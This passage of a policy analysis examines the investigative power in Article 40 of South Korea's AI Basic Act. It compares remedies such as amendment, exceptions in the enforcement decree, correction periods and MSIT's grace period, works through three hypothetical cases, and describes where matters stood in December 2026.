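The privacy law may be a better place to look for evidence. Its regulator can already demand documents from startups after a complaint, and rivals have the same reasons to abuse that process. If malicious complaints regularly ruin small companies, some should already have been ruined under the privacy law, and the association could strengthen its case considerably by naming a few.

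## Narrowing the power or suspending it

People who think Article 40 is too broad have asked for two kinds of relief. Some want the power narrowed for as long as the law lasts, so that MSIT could investigate fewer companies, or only in less intrusive ways. Others would accept MSIT not using the power for a few years. The ministry has mostly offered a pause, which helps companies sooner but is much easier to reverse.

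### Four possible remedies

The National Assembly could amend Article 40 to remove complaints as a ground for an investigation, or to copy the privacy law's stricter conditions for visits. MSIT would have to obey, and a later minister who wanted the old power back would have to persuade the Assembly to amend the law again.

The government could instead write exceptions into the enforcement decree, which MSIT drafts and the Cabinet approves without a vote in the Assembly. A decree binds the ministry, but how tightly depends on the wording. A rule that officials "must not investigate" would protect a company, but a rule that they "may decline to investigate" would leave them about as free as before. The government can also change a decree quickly. MSIT published a set of changes on 21 May 2026, according to Shin & Kim, and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI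 Act* (2026) reported that the government approved the revised decree on 14 July, less than eight weeks later.

Another remedy is to give companies time to correct a violation before they face a fine. The Act already does this for the duties that Article 40 covers, so a new rule would matter mainly for companies that fail to give advance notice or appoint a domestic representative. The Assembly could write the rule into the Act, or MSIT could adopt it as a practice, which it could later drop. Neither version would limit investigations.

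Finally, MSIT can defer investigations as a matter of policy. Article 40 allows investigations but does not require them, so the ministry can suspend them without anyone's permission and resume them by issuing another announcement. If MSIT investigated a company despite promising to defer investigations, the company might argue that it had relied on that promise. Korean administrative law protects such reliance to some extent, but if the promise included exceptions, MSIT could easily respond that one of them applied.

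| Remedy | Who can adopt it | Does it bind MSIT? | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending Article 40 | National Assembly | Yes | Another amendment |
| Exceptions in the decree | The government, on MSIT's draft | Only if the wording is mandatory | A revised decree |
| Time to correct before a fine | National Assembly, or MSIT as a practice | Only if it is in the law | An amendment, or a change of practice |
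| Deferring investigations | MSIT | Hardly | An announcement |

A pause can be written into law, however, instead of depending on a ministry's promise. The European Union recently amended its law to delay its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring and credit-scoring systems, until December 2027, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). The EU kept its transparency rules on schedule for August 2026. European companies can plan around the December 2027 date, which a regulator can't bring forward alone.

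### Exceptions in the decree

In April 2025, MSIT told startups that the enforcement decree might contain exceptions to investigations. According to Asia Business Daily, one industry representative replied that the ministry had to specify the criteria too, because otherwise officials could interpret "exceptions" however they liked. MSIT was also considering putting examples in its guidelines.

The draft decree of September 2025 matched what the representative had said. Its Article 31, which the Business Software Alliance (BSA) quoted in its comments of October 2025, let MSIT skip an investigation if "sufficient materials or evidence have already been secured". MSIT could also skip one if a report or complaint seemed to have an improper purpose, for example if it was made "for the complainant's private interest or to obstruct official duties".

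BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, objected that the draft had no test for an improper purpose. It asked MSIT to add one, along with a way to appeal. It also wanted investigations to require reasonable grounds for believing that a violation had happened, because it worried that a complaint alone could open its members' data centres and research labs to inspectors.

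Read literally, the draft's "private interest" test would let officials ignore a rival who wants to hurt a startup, but also a woman whose face somebody put in a fake video and a job applicant whom a hiring system rejected, since all three have a private interest in complaining. Officials would do better to ask whether the complainant knew the accusation was false, because even a spiteful rival may be right about a missing label.

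The exception is also weaker than BSA suggests at one point. BSA describes the draft as barring an investigation after an improper complaint, but the wording it quotes only allows MSIT to decline one. MSIT could therefore investigate even if a startup proved that the complaint was malicious.

MSIT published a revised draft on 12 November that changed the labelling rules, but BSA's comments of December 2025 quote the same two exceptions, word for word, from the new draft. The ministry's accompanying press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the exceptions in one line and adds no criteria.

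The final decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. Two accounts of it, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, and an article by Digital Today, mention no change to the exceptions. But neither discusses the exceptions, so this is only weak evidence that the wording survived.

BSA also asked MSIT to have the decree require officials to get a court's permission before any site visit. That would probably take an amendment to the Act, since a decree can hardly create a new kind of court application. A decree could more easily require reasonable grounds, but the Assembly would have to legislate if companies wanted the rule to outlast the current government.

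### How the grace period came to cover investigations

At the February 2025 hearing, Park Sung-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association went beyond exceptions and asked for the Act's support measures to start first and its regulatory parts to follow in stages, with a grace period of about two to three years. He told legislators that South Korea would be the first country to enforce such a law in full and, according to The Asia Business Daily, warned that starting with regulation could put a heavy burden on the whole industry.

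By September 2025 MSIT planned to defer fines but not investigations. Its documents described the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", as translated by Min in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min, a privacy specialist, accepted this description but disapproved of the plan, arguing that a law without the threat of fines was largely an empty shell. He expected the privacy regulator to provide meaningful oversight of AI instead.

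BSA disagreed with the ministry's description from the other side. Its December comments correctly noted that companies would still have to obey the Act from the first day, and that MSIT could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders. BSA thought these measures could expose sensitive information and damage a company's reputation even if no fine followed. Postponing fines does little for a startup that mainly fears weeks of questions and would probably never have been fined.

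Hwang Jeonga, a legislator from the governing Democratic Party, had raised the same gap with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, on 29 October. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, she wanted ventures and startups to have about three years' relief from both investigations and fines. She also proposed giving companies time to correct violations before any fine.

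Hwang cited the American think tank ITIF's concern that South Korea's rules could weaken the country's competitiveness. ITIF had recommended warnings or guidance before fines during a transition. On Article 40, though, it asked for limits on what data officials could request and did not propose a pause. It also wanted the Act's support programmes to treat companies of all sizes alike, so a pause only for startups fits poorly with its report. Hwang could still make a good case for one, largely on the separate ground that startups have fewer people to answer an investigation.

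Bae told Hwang he was considering a grace period of more than a year for fines. On investigations, he said only that the ministry was considering whether to have a grace period. Two weeks later, in its press release on the November draft, MSIT promised at least one year's grace for fines but did not mention a pause in investigations.

In December, BSA asked for something more secure, urging the government to amend the law to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the Act's duties for companies. Article 40 would have remained in the Act, but MSIT would have had no duties in force to investigate. The Assembly was already amending the Act and passed the changes on 30 December, but it did not suspend those duties.

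MSIT probably extended the grace period to investigations shortly before the Act took effect. A few days earlier, an editorial in Financial News (2026) still described two separate promises, to keep investigations to a minimum and to defer fines for at least a year. On 21 January 2026, the ministry issued a statement that, according to the regulatory news service MLex, applied the grace period to investigations as well as fines. An editorial is not a precise record of policy, and the ministry may have made the decision some weeks before the statement, but the change came between 12 November and 21 January.

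Companies got the kind of pause Hwang proposed, but for at least one year instead of about three. It also covers companies of every size.

### Do investigations stop entirely?

Reports differ on whether MSIT will investigate at all during the grace period. Jie (2026) wrote in the Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government would not. According to Digital Today, MSIT would still investigate in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration describes the same exception, and *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, a Chambers guide for lawyers, also predicts investigations in exceptional circumstances.

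The accounts with an exception are more convincing. A reporter summarising a long briefing could easily omit an exception, but three publications are unlikely to have made up the same one. MLex's summary of the ministry's statement does not mention exceptions either, but it covers the whole grace period in a single sentence. It would also be strange for a ministry to promise not to investigate even after a death.

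Sources differ on whether MSIT would also impose fines in these exceptional cases. The International Trade Administration and Chambers apply the exception to both investigations and fines, while Digital Today applies it only to investigations. If Digital Today is right, MSIT could investigate a fatal accident and order the company to fix its system, but until the grace period ended, it would not fine the company for ignoring the order.

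The Act's duties still apply during the pause, and MSIT offers advice on them through its support desk. Digital Today reported that the desk keeps consultations confidential and accepts anonymous questions. This should reassure some of the startups that were reluctant to show the ministry their internal material. Anonymity helps less with high-impact AI, because the desk often can't judge a system without details that would identify the company.

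### Three cases

A competitor could crop the label out of a startup's video and report the startup to MSIT. The current pause would protect the startup almost completely, because no one has died and no one's rights are at stake, but only while the policy lasts. The decree's exception might help if officials recognised that the label had been cropped out. Time to correct would not help, because the startup has nothing to correct. An amendment modelled on the privacy law would still let MSIT ask for the original file, but officials could visit only if the startup withheld the file or they had reason to think the startup had broken the law.

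A harder case is one in which a highly automated car kills a pedestrian and nobody outside the manufacturer knows whether the company had the risk plan that Article 34 requires. MSIT can investigate during the grace period because a death is the standard example of an exceptional case. But it would be checking the plan only after the kind of death the plan was meant to prevent.

The other remedies also have problems here. If the Assembly required evidence of a violation before MSIT could request anything, the ministry might never see the plan, since a death does not prove that the plan was missing. The privacy law avoids this problem by letting officials request documents on suspicion. Under the draft decree, officials could in theory dismiss a complaint from the victim's family because the family would have a private interest in compensation. If the plan turned out to be missing, a correction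 period would let the manufacturer write one and pay no fine, as the Act already does.

An investigation might also achieve less than the family hoped. In November, ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, criticized the system for lacking adequate procedures to decide who is responsible when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident, and to compensate victims. MSIT can find out whether a company had the required safeguards, but that does not settle who should pay. If the AI were part of a medical device, the ministry might not find a violation at all, because the November draft treated similar measures under other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, as compliance with the AI Basic Act.

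Suppose that within a month thousands of people find realistic fake videos of themselves online, most of them made with one company's app and none of them labelled. During the grace period, MSIT can investigate only if it regards this as serious social harm. Fake sexual videos of real people would probably count as human rights violations. Fake celebrity advertisements for an investment scam could cost victims a lot of money without clearly fitting the exception. The published descriptions give examples but no threshold, such as a number of victims, so MSIT would decide. This uncertainty is awkward because MSIT asked for Article 40 partly to deal with deepfakes.

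The decree's evidence exception could be useful in this case because anyone can see that the labels are missing. Officials might skip a long investigation and, presumably, move straight to ordering the company to add the labels. Giving the company time to correct the problem would let the app keep producing unlabelled videos until the deadline. An amendment modelled on the privacy law would work well, because the videos would give officials reason to believe that the company had broken the law, and they could then visit if they needed its records.

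That kind of amendment works best across the three cases. It would spare an honest startup a visit and still let MSIT ask questions before a disaster happens. But only the Assembly can pass it, while MSIT could announce a pause within weeks.

### The position in December 2026

The grace period's first year ends on 22 January 2027. According to Jie, officials said when it began that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. By early December 2026, the press had reported no decision. MSIT promised "at least" a year, so the pause does not end automatically in January, but a company planning for February cannot tell whether a complaint might lead to an inspection.

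The timetable for new guidelines makes this worse. In September 2026 Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported that the government had started revising its guidelines on which systems count as high-impact and what their operators must do. The government aimed to publish them in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest. MSIT could therefore resume investigations five months before companies saw the new criteria. Extending the pause for high-impact duties until the guidelines are out would be easy to justify.

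The labelling rules may also change. The Electronic Times reported in September that an Assembly committee was reviewing a bill to divide labelling duties between companies that develop AI models and those that use them in their services. One legal expert told the newspaper that developers should do the labelling because they are the ones who can add invisible watermarks. If the bill passes in that form, a small video website running on another firm's model might have much less to fear from a complaint about a missing watermark, even if Article 40 stays the same.

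Press coverage of the 2026 bills mentions none that would amend Article 40. Edaily reported in July that the Assembly was still working on laws to promote the AI industry. The revised decree approved that month dealt with public procurement, support for startups and help for people who have trouble using AI. According to Chambers, MSIT planned to start a task force in February to consider changes to the Act and its guidelines. The task force could have proposed narrower grounds for investigations, but no such proposal has appeared in the press.

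Article 40 may become more important. In November the government adopted a framework to prevent overlapping AI laws. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026), the framework relies first on the AI Basic Act and existing laws, with separate laws for gaps such as defence and security. Legislators who want new duties for AI companies may therefore add them to the AI Basic Act, and would then have to decide whether MSIT can also use Article 40 to investigate compliance with those duties.
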